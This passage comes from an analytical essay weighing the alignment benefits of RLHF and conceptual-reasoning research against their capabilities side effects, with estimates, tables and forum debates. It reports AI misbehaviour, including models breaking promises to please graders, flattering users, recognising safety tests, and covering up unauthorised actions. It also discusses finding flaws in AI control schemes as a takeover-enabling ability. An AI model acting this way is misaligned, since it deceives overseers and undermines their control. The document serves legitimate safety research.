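| How much does that money shorten the timeline? | No more than other AI money | 3 to 5 times as much as other AI money |
| How much sooner does AGI come? | 1–2 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano's "few days" is an estimate of one man's contribution over four years, while Habryka's "8 to 16 weeks" is an estimate of the effect of a whole product. If RLHF accounts for half of that product's impact, RLHF's share is four to eight weeks. Someone who also thinks there was an even chance that another team would have built RLHF in time would halve that again, to two to four weeks, but must then halve the alignment benefit as well.

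Whether somebody else would have built it depended partly on what John Schulman would have done, which neither Christiano nor Habryka could test. Christiano credited Schulman's team with making ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI.

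The question about imitation looked easier to test, because OpenAI sold access to two suitable models. It trained text-davinci-002 with supervised methods and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter who used OpenAI's models most days of the week agreed, and had noticed a much bigger jump between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day of its release.

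But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. According to one commenter, OpenAI had trained the older model on those of its outputs that human reviewers rated highest, which some researchers would call a form of reinforcement learning. Without RLHF, that model might not have existed either. The newer model may also have learned from different data.

In February 2023, Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, provided more evidence. The chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and concluded that it was the result of using the next best method after RLHF and that this method doesn't produce a commercially viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early Google model didn't, even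 though neither of those models had been trained with RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail far more seriously than ChatGPT.

Another participant's suggestion would explain why both had evidence for their views. RLHF may do only a little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about the bad ones. If that is right, ChatGPT became fit to sell because RLHF prevented bad answers, which is also what an alignment researcher would count as the benefit. No rival could then have supplied the commercial benefit of RLHF without the alignment benefit.

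### What such training achieves

The dispute so far has been about the harm, but the evidence on the benefit has improved a good deal since 2023, and some of it is encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judges most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human, but he remains very worried about future models.

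Training also works on specific failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the best methods their AI agents invented for problems such as deception still helped when an auditor tested the model over several turns of conversation. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on.

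OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at good traits, such as truthfulness and accepting correction, improved models on several alignment tests that it hadn't trained them for. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with open models and new data. On one small model, 100 training steps with 512 sampled answers each were enough to reproduce the main results, and the model also behaved better when users told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

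The less encouraging evidence concerns why trained models behave well. A model that pursues its developer's goals and a model that pursues a high score act identically as long as the grader, the process that scores answers during training, rewards what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished by any means. The researchers then gave both copies a task that a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

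The tested versions of OpenAI's o3 came from different points in a training run designed to improve its capabilities. The percentages show how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

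The later version kept its promise mainly when it believed that the grader wanted it to. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more and more as training went on, even on trivial matters such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that when a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray line of data implied that a grader was rewarding even ones, the model answered 4.

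The results don't show that RLHF failed, because the run didn't use it. Its graders were automatic rather than human, and it included no safety training. If anything, the results suggest that today's capabilities training creates more problems for alignment training to fix. But RLHF also trains a model towards somebody's judgement of its answers, and Christiano acknowledged the risk in 2023, when he wrote that models trained with RLHF would likely try to produce whatever people rate highly, including by harmful means.

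Højmark and colleagues argue that standard alignment training may not remove the problem. When developers punish a model for breaking a promise, it may learn only that graders dislike broken promises in situations like that one. Its score on an alignment test then reflects how well it predicts what the testers want. If so, some of the units of alignment that developers record after such training are units of skill at pleasing graders, and nobody can tell from the scores how many.

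It isn't clear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a training-course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning has this effect. Most of the discussion still rests on qualitative arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training, which should eventually help explain why results like these differ.

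Models also misbehave outside tests, despite their alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now tries to find out why models do such things and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey expects a model's written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to these questions, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

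### How much alignment RLHF would have to deliver

Nobody in the dispute estimated the benefit of RLHF in weeks, but we can calculate how large it had to be to offset the harm. With 300 alignment researchers, as in the 2023 guess, the whole field does a little over three person-years of work in four days. Christiano's contribution had to be worth that much if he was right that RLHF sped up AI by four days. If RLHF sped up AI by four to eight weeks, as Habryka's figures imply, it had to be worth between 23 and 46 person-years of average alignment research.

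Someone who thinks RLHF was worth 100 person-years can therefore accept Habryka's estimate of the harm and still approve of RLHF, while someone who thinks it did nothing for the alignment of much stronger systems will disapprove even on Christiano's estimate. The argument about ChatGPT and investment can change the minds only of people whose views fall in between. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle who is right, because it comes from models that are still much less capable than the ones people are worried about.

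RLHF is also a poor guide to how much an ordinary alignment project speeds up capabilities. People discuss it because it became one of the most commercially important methods in AI, and they don't write posts about the many alignment papers that no company used. It does rule out the assumption that such a small field can't affect the pace of AI, since one defender of RLHF estimates that he sped it up by several days.

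The counterfactual question also applies to the benefit. If other people would have developed RLHF a few years later, Christiano's work gave alignment researchers only a head start, and the value of the work depends on what they could do with that time. By his own account, he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. The argument against his work that he finds most compelling is that he could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

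## Judging work that makes AI better at alignment research

The instruction-following team sped up AI as a side effect, but some researchers now deliberately improve the abilities they think AI needs to do more alignment research. Anyone defending this work has to show that it improves the right abilities.

Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wants to improve what he and his colleagues call conceptual reasoning. This means reasoning about questions where nobody can check the answer and people have to rely on argument. Philosophy is the standard example, but much of AI safety qualifies too. His colleague Cooper points out that safety researchers have to think about systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent.

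*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) argues that once AI can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, it might produce far more of it than they do. Much would then depend on how early that happens relative to the arrival of dangerous abilities. The team's earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, states the same aim of making AI assistants useful for conceptual safety research at a lower level of general capability.

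Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that an AI good at alignment research would need to handle messy conceptual questions, and that handing research over to AI is safer while models are less capable. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, wants AI to get better at strategy so it can help people arrange a pause, but warns that this could also make things worse.

The main argument against this work comes from the 2026 forum essay whose author worried that faster AI would leave campaigners and engineers less time. The author isn't confident that such work does net harm, but thinks it takes unnecessary risks when other projects look equally promising. Oesterheld answered the essay point by point in the comments.

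### What outsiders can change

Oesterheld isn't very worried about speeding up general abilities such as programming or running AI experiments. Companies already train those as hard as they can, so a few outsiders working on them will do little harm or good. If an alignment researcher wanted to make AI a better programmer so that it could run alignment experiments, Oesterheld would object mainly that companies were going to do it anyway, so the researcher's time would be better spent on something companies neglect.

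Suppose 10,000 people are improving AI's ability to do AI research and ten are improving its philosophical reasoning. If progress is proportional to headcount, one more person working for a year brings the first ability forward by 53 minutes and the second by five weeks. This applies the units argument to single abilities instead of whole fields. The difference in headcount also explains how the two sides could deserve different counterfactual discounts, since others are much more likely to do the first kind of work than the second.

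However, the large effect on philosophy also means that more progress could carry over to AI research. If just 1% of those five weeks did, the project would bring AI's ability to do AI research forward by almost nine hours, ten times as much as a year of work aimed directly at it. Nine hours is still small next to five weeks, but the crowd of 10,000 doesn't guarantee a negligible side effect, because its size depends on how much carries over from one ability to the other.

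Some areas of capabilities research also have fewer people working on them. The essay's author points out that openly available models may be easier to advance than the leading companies' private ones, and that advancing them could be dangerous too. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues more generally that claims that an advance was coming soon anyway should meet a higher standard of proof, because companies have strong incentives to advance capabilities and few alignment researchers have time to rebut each claim.

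Oesterheld says the essay missed a more serious externality. Some abilities would help an AI take over but are far from anything companies are trying to train. His example is finding flaws in control schemes for misaligned models. Since nobody else is working on that ability, an outside project could improve it a lot.

| Ability | How hard companies train it | Effect of an outside project | What follows, on Oesterheld's view |
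|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and AI research | Very hard | Small | Little harm, but a poor use of time |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Little | Large | Worth doing |
| Finding flaws in control schemes | Little | Large | The externality to worry about |

Neglect therefore makes a project more powerful without making it safer. The last two rows may also be hard to distinguish. People who design control schemes want help finding flaws in them, and a model that reasons well about AI strategy may also reason well about its own strategy. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, which describes the projects he supervises there, acknowledges that many of the skills needed for important future work also create the risk. His team therefore looks for abilities that do more good than harm and that ordinary training will neglect or even damage, for instance by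 teaching models to flatter.

### The Ainu analogy

The essay argues that there is a tension in this position. Supporters seem to believe that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning but can't do much for general capabilities, because companies have already made the easy improvements there. If the two kinds of ability overlap, as the author thinks they do, it is hard to see how both beliefs could be true.

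Oesterheld replies with an analogy in which one of the last speakers of Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, wants AI models to be able to debate ethics in it. The speaker could make models much better at this but has no way to make them much better at debating ethics in English, even though the two abilities overlap heavily. So it can be easy for outsiders to improve models' performance on a task that overlaps with general abilities, even when they can't improve the general abilities themselves.

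He thinks philosophy may be in a similar position. If a model never did any complicated mathematics in a text about consciousness during training, it might do badly as soon as the word "consciousness" appears. A few examples could be enough to fix this, because the model already knows the mathematics. When his team built a dataset on decision theory, older Claude models sometimes reasoned that an action was better "because 0>1". He doesn't remember them making mistakes like that in other contexts.

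Whether the analogy holds depends on what the model lacks. Suppose its philosophy score is the quality of its general reasoning, 0.8, multiplied by the share of that reasoning it manages to apply to philosophy, 0.5. Training that doubles the share would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing anything else, as in the Ainu case. But the model would also score the same 0.4 if its general reasoning were only 0.4 and it already applied all of it to philosophy. Then only better general reasoning could raise the score, and that would improve other subjects as well.

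### Shared bottlenecks

The essay's author thinks philosophy is closer to the second case. Today's models have poor judgement about what to believe, handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses hold back AI research in general as well as alignment research. The author grants that a narrow skill such as philosophy would do less to automate AI research than a broad one, but doubts that anyone can train it separately.

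One commenter asked how a model that reasoned roughly as well as a human philosopher would speed up AI research. The commenter thought that progress in AI depends on a few narrow skills, such as designing network architectures, and that being able to judge philosophical arguments wouldn't help much with those. The author answered that designing architectures was exactly the worry, because giving models a lasting memory, or enabling them to keep learning after training, seems to depend mainly on thinking well about problems with no known answer.

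Oesterheld thinks this treats two abilities, creativity and philosophy, as one. Mathematicians and engineers need creativity as much as philosophers do, and companies have a much better way to train it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem many times and a program checks the results. If one attempt in a billion contains a clever new idea that works, the program can find and reward it. In philosophy, nobody could pick that attempt out of the billion, and training would be more likely to reward confusion or teach the model to fool its grader. Oesterheld writes that, apart from some very easy steps, training models on philosophy would be the last thing he considered if he wanted to make them more creative at AI research.

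He also argues that some parts of philosophy have little to do with predicting the world. A model can become better at moral philosophy, or at thinking about which values an AI should have, without becoming better at predicting experimental results. This is the most convincing part of his reply, but it applies to only part of the programme. Many conceptual questions in alignment, such as whether a training method will produce a deceptive model, require predictions about the world, and someone who answers them well would probably be useful to a capabilities team.

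Another commenter defended philosophy on the grounds that if there are objective moral truths and our best guess about them is wrong, successfully aligning a superintelligence to that guess might be worse than extinction. This argument doesn't depend on the speed of research. Someone who believes it could accept a shorter timeline in return for better moral philosophy, but most of the people who would also have less time don't share that view.

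### Datasets and techniques

The author also worries that a method developed for philosophy will be used to improve other abilities. When researchers added the phrase "let's think step by step" to their prompts, models reasoned better on all sorts of tasks. The author credits this technique, which looked like a harmless way to get more out of an existing model, with leading to today's reasoning models. Training on logic problems has likewise improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The author would change position if shown examples of narrow abilities improved by a method with no wider use.

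Oesterheld agrees that techniques usually generalise, so he mostly proposes producing data rather than inventing new techniques. Examples include recording philosophers' discussions, building tests that developers can try to improve on, and writing the questions and grading instructions that would make an existing training method work for philosophy. Researchers at AI companies often tell him that his datasets are too far from what customers ask for to be much help. He reports that, in their experience, training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far at smaller scales. He counts longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions as exceptions, and adds that he is no expert on the question.

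That exception applies to the team in the opening example. Their method is the kind of training that Oesterheld believes generalises well, so his defence of philosophy datasets doesn't cover it.

He accepts that some techniques may help philosophy more than other fields. In mathematics and programming, companies will use a program to check answers where they can. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model grades the answers, may be a worse method overall and so add little in those fields, but philosophy has nothing better. He still wouldn't make it a priority, because plenty of other people will always be exploring such methods.

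*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment in which researchers used a small dataset to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, to rate critiques of arguments the way human experts had rated them. They then measured how far its rankings of critiques it hadn't seen differed from the experts' rankings. Over five different divisions of the data, training closed about half the gap in this error between Qwen and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

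On one of those divisions, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. When the researchers trained for four times as many passes through the data, it fell to 0.053, using only 262 critiques. The biggest change was in how the model rated AI-written critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless. On one division, the untrained model gave 29% of them at least 0.9 out of 1, while the trained model gave none of them a score that high. Most of the improvement survived when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases.

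This supports Oesterheld's claim that outsiders can greatly improve a neglected ability with an ordinary training method. It provides no evidence about side effects, because the researchers reported no tests of programming, mathematics or AI research. It also concerns judging arguments, which is easier than producing good ones.

As a next step, they suggest using such a judge as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The dataset would then become part of a technique that companies would want, since they have no reliable grader for questions whose answers can't be checked. The researchers expect models to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A solution to that problem would probably be useful well beyond philosophy.

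### Trust and handing research over

Even an AI that was brilliant at philosophy would be no use to alignment if nobody could believe what it wrote. The essay's author thinks trust will be the real limit, since skill will probably come with more capable models anyway and trust may not. Models already flatter users and break the rules their developers set for them, and the author expects worse as training becomes more extreme.

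Oesterheld replies that models are already trustworthy enough for ordinary progress to help. He finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more useful for experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1, and expects similar gains in conceptual research if models stay about as aligned as they are now. Fixing some kinds of misalignment, for example by designing graders that models can't easily trick, may also look much like ordinary capabilities work.

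Their disagreement is easier to see with dates. AI can take over a piece of alignment research only when it is good enough and people can trust it, so

months of usable AI research = date of dangerous AI − the later of (date AI is good enough, date people can trust it)

Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months away, and a conceptual reasoning project makes AI good enough at alignment research three months sooner but also brings dangerous AI a quarter of a month closer.

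| Case | AI good enough | People can trust it | Dangerous AI | Usable months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust comes early, no project | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 36 | 12 |
| Trust comes early, conceptual project | Month 21 | Month 18 | Month 35.75 | 14.75 |
| Trust comes late, no project | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 |
| Trust comes late, conceptual project | Month 21 | Month 30 | Month 35.75 | 5.75 |
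| Trust comes late, project on trust instead | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 36 | 9 |

The project adds almost three months of AI research if trust comes early, but if trust comes late, it adds nothing and everyone loses a week. Trust can come early for some work and late for other work. A researcher who checks each step can use a model they wouldn't trust to run a whole programme. Oesterheld's example involves this kind of supervised work, while the author was writing about high-stakes research that people hand over to AI.

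The distinction between skill and trust is also less clear than the formula assumes. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from John Wentworth's argument that the most likely cause of catastrophe is AI "slop" (work that looks good but isn't) rather than scheming (a model deliberately deceiving people). Researchers might rely on a plausible but mistaken solution to alignment and build something they can't control. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* claims that training has made models more convincing faster than it has made them truthful, and it didn't find that the early reasoning models had reversed this.

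If slop is the main danger, a model that can tell a good argument from a fluent bad one is both more skilled and more trustworthy. The trained judge that stopped overrating worthless critiques is a small example. This overlap helps Oesterheld's case, because a project on conceptual reasoning would then move both dates in the formula earlier. But the post concludes that the interests of capabilities and alignment researchers converge here, and customers don't want slop either, which counts against the claim that companies neglect the problem.

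Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether people can safely automate alignment research, says pessimists need to show that it would be harder to automate than capabilities research or other sciences, even with models that don't scheme. AI companies will also need help with tasks that are hard to judge. One participant in the same discussion expected market pressure to make AI good at conceptual work, because ordinary science requires it.

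That is a good sign that AI will learn to do alignment research, but it weakens the case for paying outsiders to teach it. AI may also not learn it soon enough. Another participant pointed out that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. A team can often test a new architecture by training a model and measuring the result, but there may be no safe way to test a theory about the goals of a superintelligence. That participant concluded that society would need laws or norms that slow capabilities research.

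### Projects with fewer side effects

The essay's author would rather work on alignment directly. The suggested projects include studying midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its later fine-tuning, and stopping models from noticing when they are in a safety test. The second seems to have few side effects, because customers gain little from a model that can't recognise a test. The author is less sure about stopping models from gaming their scores, because that would also make AI agents easier to use for other things.

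A commenter suggested working to get safety researchers enough computing power and access to the best models. Automated safety research would need both under almost any forecast, and the commenter thought this work was less likely to speed up AI capabilities.

Oesterheld finds such lists unconvincing on their own, because anyone can answer a proposal by naming another project without that drawback. The other project will have its own drawbacks, so one has to compare the benefits as well. Another commenter added that better AI researchers would speed up the author's preferred projects too. The author agreed that this was possible but considered it indirect. Direct alignment work still has plenty of easy gains that people can pursue now.

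AI is least helpful to people whose work depends on time rather than research. The author doubts that AI from six months in the future would help campaigners get bills through Congress much faster, while an AI company would find those models very useful. The author also suspects that AI skill at lobbying would favour the companies, which have the most computing power and may keep their best models to themselves. Oesterheld would instead train AI to judge whether there should be a pause, which he thinks would favour whichever side is right. He would be happy to train it on campaigners' substantive arguments but wary of using material on the psychology of persuasion.

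### What the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures

The argument so far depends on being able to tell whether conceptual reasoning improves separately from everything else. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Oesterheld's team built with Anthropic, combines three tests into a score where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) makes up 60% of the score. It consists of 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings. A model rates the arguments, and according to Epoch AI, its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Judging an argument is easier than settling the question it is about, so experts can agree on the ratings even when they disagree about the conclusion. To check this, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven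 to eight hours discussing them.

The experts still disagree somewhat, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Others cross-checked some of them, but a model that learned to rate arguments as Cooper does would score well whether or not those ratings were right.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) makes up 20% of the index. It asks separate copies of a model for related opinions and checks whether those opinions are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't give two claims a higher chance of both being true than it gives either one. The full set has nearly 14,000 such checks, but only the 567 that the team approved by hand count towards the index. A model that fails them can't be reasoning well, but passing doesn't show that its opinions are right,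 since they may be consistently wrong.

The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody can predict the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with copies of itself. Another 130 questions about which theory of such decisions the model prefers aren't scored, because they have no agreed answer. According to Epoch AI, guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right.

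These parts give a maximum realistic score of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. DTBench has little room left to measure improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Scores on the whole index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects models to approach the limit of LMCA in about a year.

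Epoch AI also maintains an index of general capabilities, and its top score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. We would expect both indices to rise linearly over the same period if conceptual reasoning simply followed general ability, but companies could also have improved the two separately. There is weak evidence that the two can diverge. Fable 5 is Anthropic's best model on many other tests, but Opus 5 beat it on the conceptual reasoning index. However, Fable 5 refused some of the questions and the team filled the gaps with answers from Opus 5, so the score doesn't reflect Fable 5's ability alone.

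The index can therefore show that models are getting better at judging arguments, but not why. Showing why would require an improvement at a given level of general capability, which is the test from *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The trend also counts somewhat against the claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected. The rise started well before the team published its index, and if models will reach the limit of LMCA within a year anyway, an outside project can bring that forward by only months. Those months may be very valuable if AI is about to become dangerous, but the project shouldn't get credit for the whole improvement.

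### An experiment that would decide it

An experiment could settle the dispute over whether training a model in philosophy also makes it better at AI research. A team would train one copy of a strong model on conceptual data and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then test both on new philosophical arguments and realistic AI research tasks. The research tasks would have to include some without checkable answers, such as choosing between research directions, because the essay predicts that philosophy training would help there.

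The team should also test for dangerous abilities. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* proposes measuring desirable kinds of reasoning against undesirable ones, for instance by checking whether a model that becomes more consistent about probabilities also becomes better at strategic deception or more inclined to it. Given Oesterheld's worry, the team could also test how well each copy finds flaws in a control scheme.

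To find out whether the technique spreads, a second team would apply the same recipe to AI research instead of philosophy. A higher score for rating arguments matters only if it leads to better research, so another test would have alignment researchers work with one copy or the other, assigned at random. Judges who didn't know which copy had helped would then compare the results.

Suppose the philosophy copy got much better at philosophy and helped the alignment researchers, but was no better at AI research, and the second team got nothing from the recipe. That would be an example of the narrow improvement the essay's author asked for. If the copy also got better at AI research, the Ainu analogy would fail and the project would need a good ratio like any other.

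The hard part is detecting a small leak. Epoch AI's index rises 14 points a year, so a week of progress is about a quarter of a point. The margin of error for a single model can be much wider. For OpenAI's o1-mini, it runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress. An experiment that only compared two such scores could miss a leak equal to several weeks of the whole field's progress. Giving both copies the same tasks many times would narrow the margin, but it would be expensive.

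A result from a small model might not hold for a large one, since the reports Oesterheld relies on are about smaller scales. The most informative test would use one of the strongest models, so an AI company would probably have to run it or help run it. If the recipe worked for AI research, that company would be among the first to know.

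## Checking the estimate for motivated reasoning

The estimate depends on guesses about whose work to count, what a unit is, how close a rival was and how much alignment research is serial. This leaves room for motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true. Someone who hopes to carry on with the instruction-following method can make the estimate favour it, without being dishonest, by settling every doubtful point in that direction.

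### The critics' charge

According to a commenter on Soares's 2022 post, this argument is very prone to wishful thinking because most of the ways a project could advance alignment lie in the future. People can therefore reason their way to either answer, and those doing the work usually want to conclude that it does more good than harm.

In a later forum exchange, for example, Soares asked people to stop directly pushing the frontier of capabilities. A commenter asked how to judge a plan that would lose some time if it failed but would bring the world a tenth of the way to aligned AGI if it worked. The plan also had a 20% chance of gaining time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. Nobody could check either estimate until long after the project had ended.

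The commenter's real-life example was METR, then called ARC Evals. Its work appeared in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that had the model work on tasks by itself. The commenter estimated the speedup at a few weeks at most, since others were building similar programs anyway, and thought the benefits seemed "quite strong". If that means AGI arriving a few weeks sooner, it is about the same effect Christiano thought ChatGPT had. The benefits would have to be large to outweigh this, but the commenter gave no figure for them.

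Soares's request exempted alignment researchers who occasionally, and with regret, speed up AI. A reader replied that anyone likely to see the request would place themselves in that group. Soares had already accepted that some people who just want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment research, but thought the request was still worth making to people who openly push the frontier.

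### Suspicious convergence

The commenter under the 2022 post called the units argument a classic case of "suspicious and surprising convergence". The phrase comes from an essay for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In the essay, Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too.

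Eleanor has reason to be suspicious even if the arts do improve people's lives. Two good qualities often go together without reaching their peak in the same place. The tennis players with the fastest serves, for instance, aren't the best players. Suppose that how good a project is for a researcher's career has a correlation of 0.5 with how good it is for the world. If the researcher can choose between only two projects, the better one for the career is also the better one for the world two times in three. With twenty projects, the best for the career is also the best for the world only about one time in five. (Both figures assume normal distributions.)

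The coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, when the two qualities are closely related, or when a few options are far ahead of the rest. It is also less surprising when the claim is weaker. A researcher who says that the instruction-following method is the best possible use of their time is in Oliver's position, but the units argument depends only on the much weaker claim that the method does more good than harm.

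The essay also describes a warning sign, which is that someone learns of an important new consideration and changes only the reasons they give for what they were already doing. For example, many people who become effective altruists stay in the careers they already had and then explain why those careers are best. The writer suspected the same of their own decision to stay in medicine. The equivalent here is a researcher who chose a project before hearing of capabilities externalities and, after hearing of them, keeps the project and adds a calculation to justify it.

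### Pay, status and colleagues

Critics give several reasons why a researcher might want a particular answer, and one is pay. One forum essay compares independent alignment work at $90,000 a year with a capabilities job at $250,000, a difference of $800,000 over five years. The figures are illustrative, because the author couldn't find data on what the two kinds of work pay. Someone doing alignment research inside an AI company may not have to choose between alignment work and a higher salary, as long as they can keep believing that their work is alignment research.

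Status works in a similar way. Capabilities researchers get credit for real achievements because anyone can test whether a model has a new ability. The success of alignment work is much harder to judge, so alignment researchers get credit for work that looks useful to their colleagues. The same essay observes that DeepMind and OpenAI both started with a mission to build safe AI and moved towards profitable products. Its author knew of no organisation that had moved from capabilities towards alignment.

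Colleagues also influence what a researcher finds acceptable. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that alignment staff at companies will settle for whatever ratio of alignment to capabilities progress they can defend to their acquaintances. If so, and if those acquaintances accept one unit for one, projects will cluster just above that ratio, even when the researchers could have done much better. The post offers no data, but it does suggest sending companies people who have many ideas and drop them easily. They can keep the idea with the best ratio, while someone committed to a single big idea has to defend whatever ratio it has.

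### How small amounts of optimism add up

Suppose a project would advance alignment by 30 days if everything went well, and will bring AGI three days closer regardless. It gains the full 30 days only if the method works and keeps working in much stronger systems, companies adopt it, and it solves a problem that was holding up alignment.

| | Neutral estimate | Hopeful estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | 50% | 60% |
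| It still works on much stronger systems | 40% | 50% |
| Companies adopt it | 50% | 60% |
| The problem was holding alignment up | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 5% | 10.8% |
| Expected gain | 1.5 days | 3.2 days |
| Loss | 3 days | 3 days |
| Worth doing? | No | Yes |

The hopeful researcher added only ten percentage points to each row. Few colleagues would object to any one of those changes, but together they more than double the expected gain and reverse the answer. Overestimating each of *n* factors by a multiple *k* inflates their product by *k* to the power *n*, so four overestimates of 20% about double the result, and four of 50% multiply it by about five.

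Motivated reasoning is unlikely to change the verdict on a project that passes by a wide enough margin. With the worldwide headcounts of 2023, the instruction-following method gained about 96 times as much time as it lost. A team that had made four factors three times too large, and the gain therefore 81 times too large, would still be right that the gain exceeded the loss. With the headcounts of the four leading companies, the same project gains just under five days and loses a little under two, so four overestimates of 30% each would cancel the benefit. The choice between the two headcounts changes the margin more than thirtyfold, so it leaves more room for wishful thinking than any of the probabilities.

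### Overestimating the harm

Fear can distort the estimate too. In a discussion of a forum post that criticises the alignment community for being too cautious, the post's author named three ways this happens. The first is loss aversion, which makes people fear making AI more dangerous more than they value making it safer. The second is status quo bias, which makes people feel responsible for the effects of what they do but not for the effects of doing nothing. The third is that frightened people doubt an uncertain benefit but readily believe an equally uncertain harm. For example, they may accept that one published paper brings AGI closer while doubting that worried capabilities researchers make the risk more credible to others.

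These biases can reverse the answer just as easily. Someone who counts each lost day twice will reject a project that gains five days and loses three. If the hopeful column in the table is accurate, someone who takes ten points off each row will turn down a project worth doing.

People who refuse a project aren't always misjudging its consequences, though. A commenter who disagreed with much of the post suggested that some people follow a principle like "first, do no harm", and noted that somebody who builds AGI on weekdays and campaigns against it at weekends can look hypocritical. A person who refuses for reasons like these may agree with every number in the estimate. The post's author wanted people to stop worrying about timelines altogether. The commenter thought this was a bad plan, because some projects shorten timelines a great deal for almost no benefit.

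Caution is also easier to defend in public. Christiano had to defend his part in RLHF two years after he left OpenAI. A researcher who turns down a useful project seldom has to explain the lost benefit, and colleagues who worry about AI may think better of them for declining.

### What a motive proves

None of this shows that a particular estimate is wrong. Oliver may want the opera to be best for human welfare and also be right that it is. Rejecting a conclusion because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But the essay on convergence adds that Eleanor should give Oliver's arguments somewhat less weight, because he has probably selected them. It compares him to a religious apologist, whose presentation of the evidence is a poor guide to its overall balance.

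Suppose, for illustration, that half of all dual-use projects do more good than harm, and that a researcher who wants to continue would approve 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The researcher's approval then raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to only 54%. This is very weak evidence for the project, though not evidence against it, so anyone who wants to know more has to examine the researcher's reasons. A rejection from the same researcher would be far more informative, because it would lower the chance to 20%. For the same reason, an approval is most informative when it comes from somebody known to dislike such projects.

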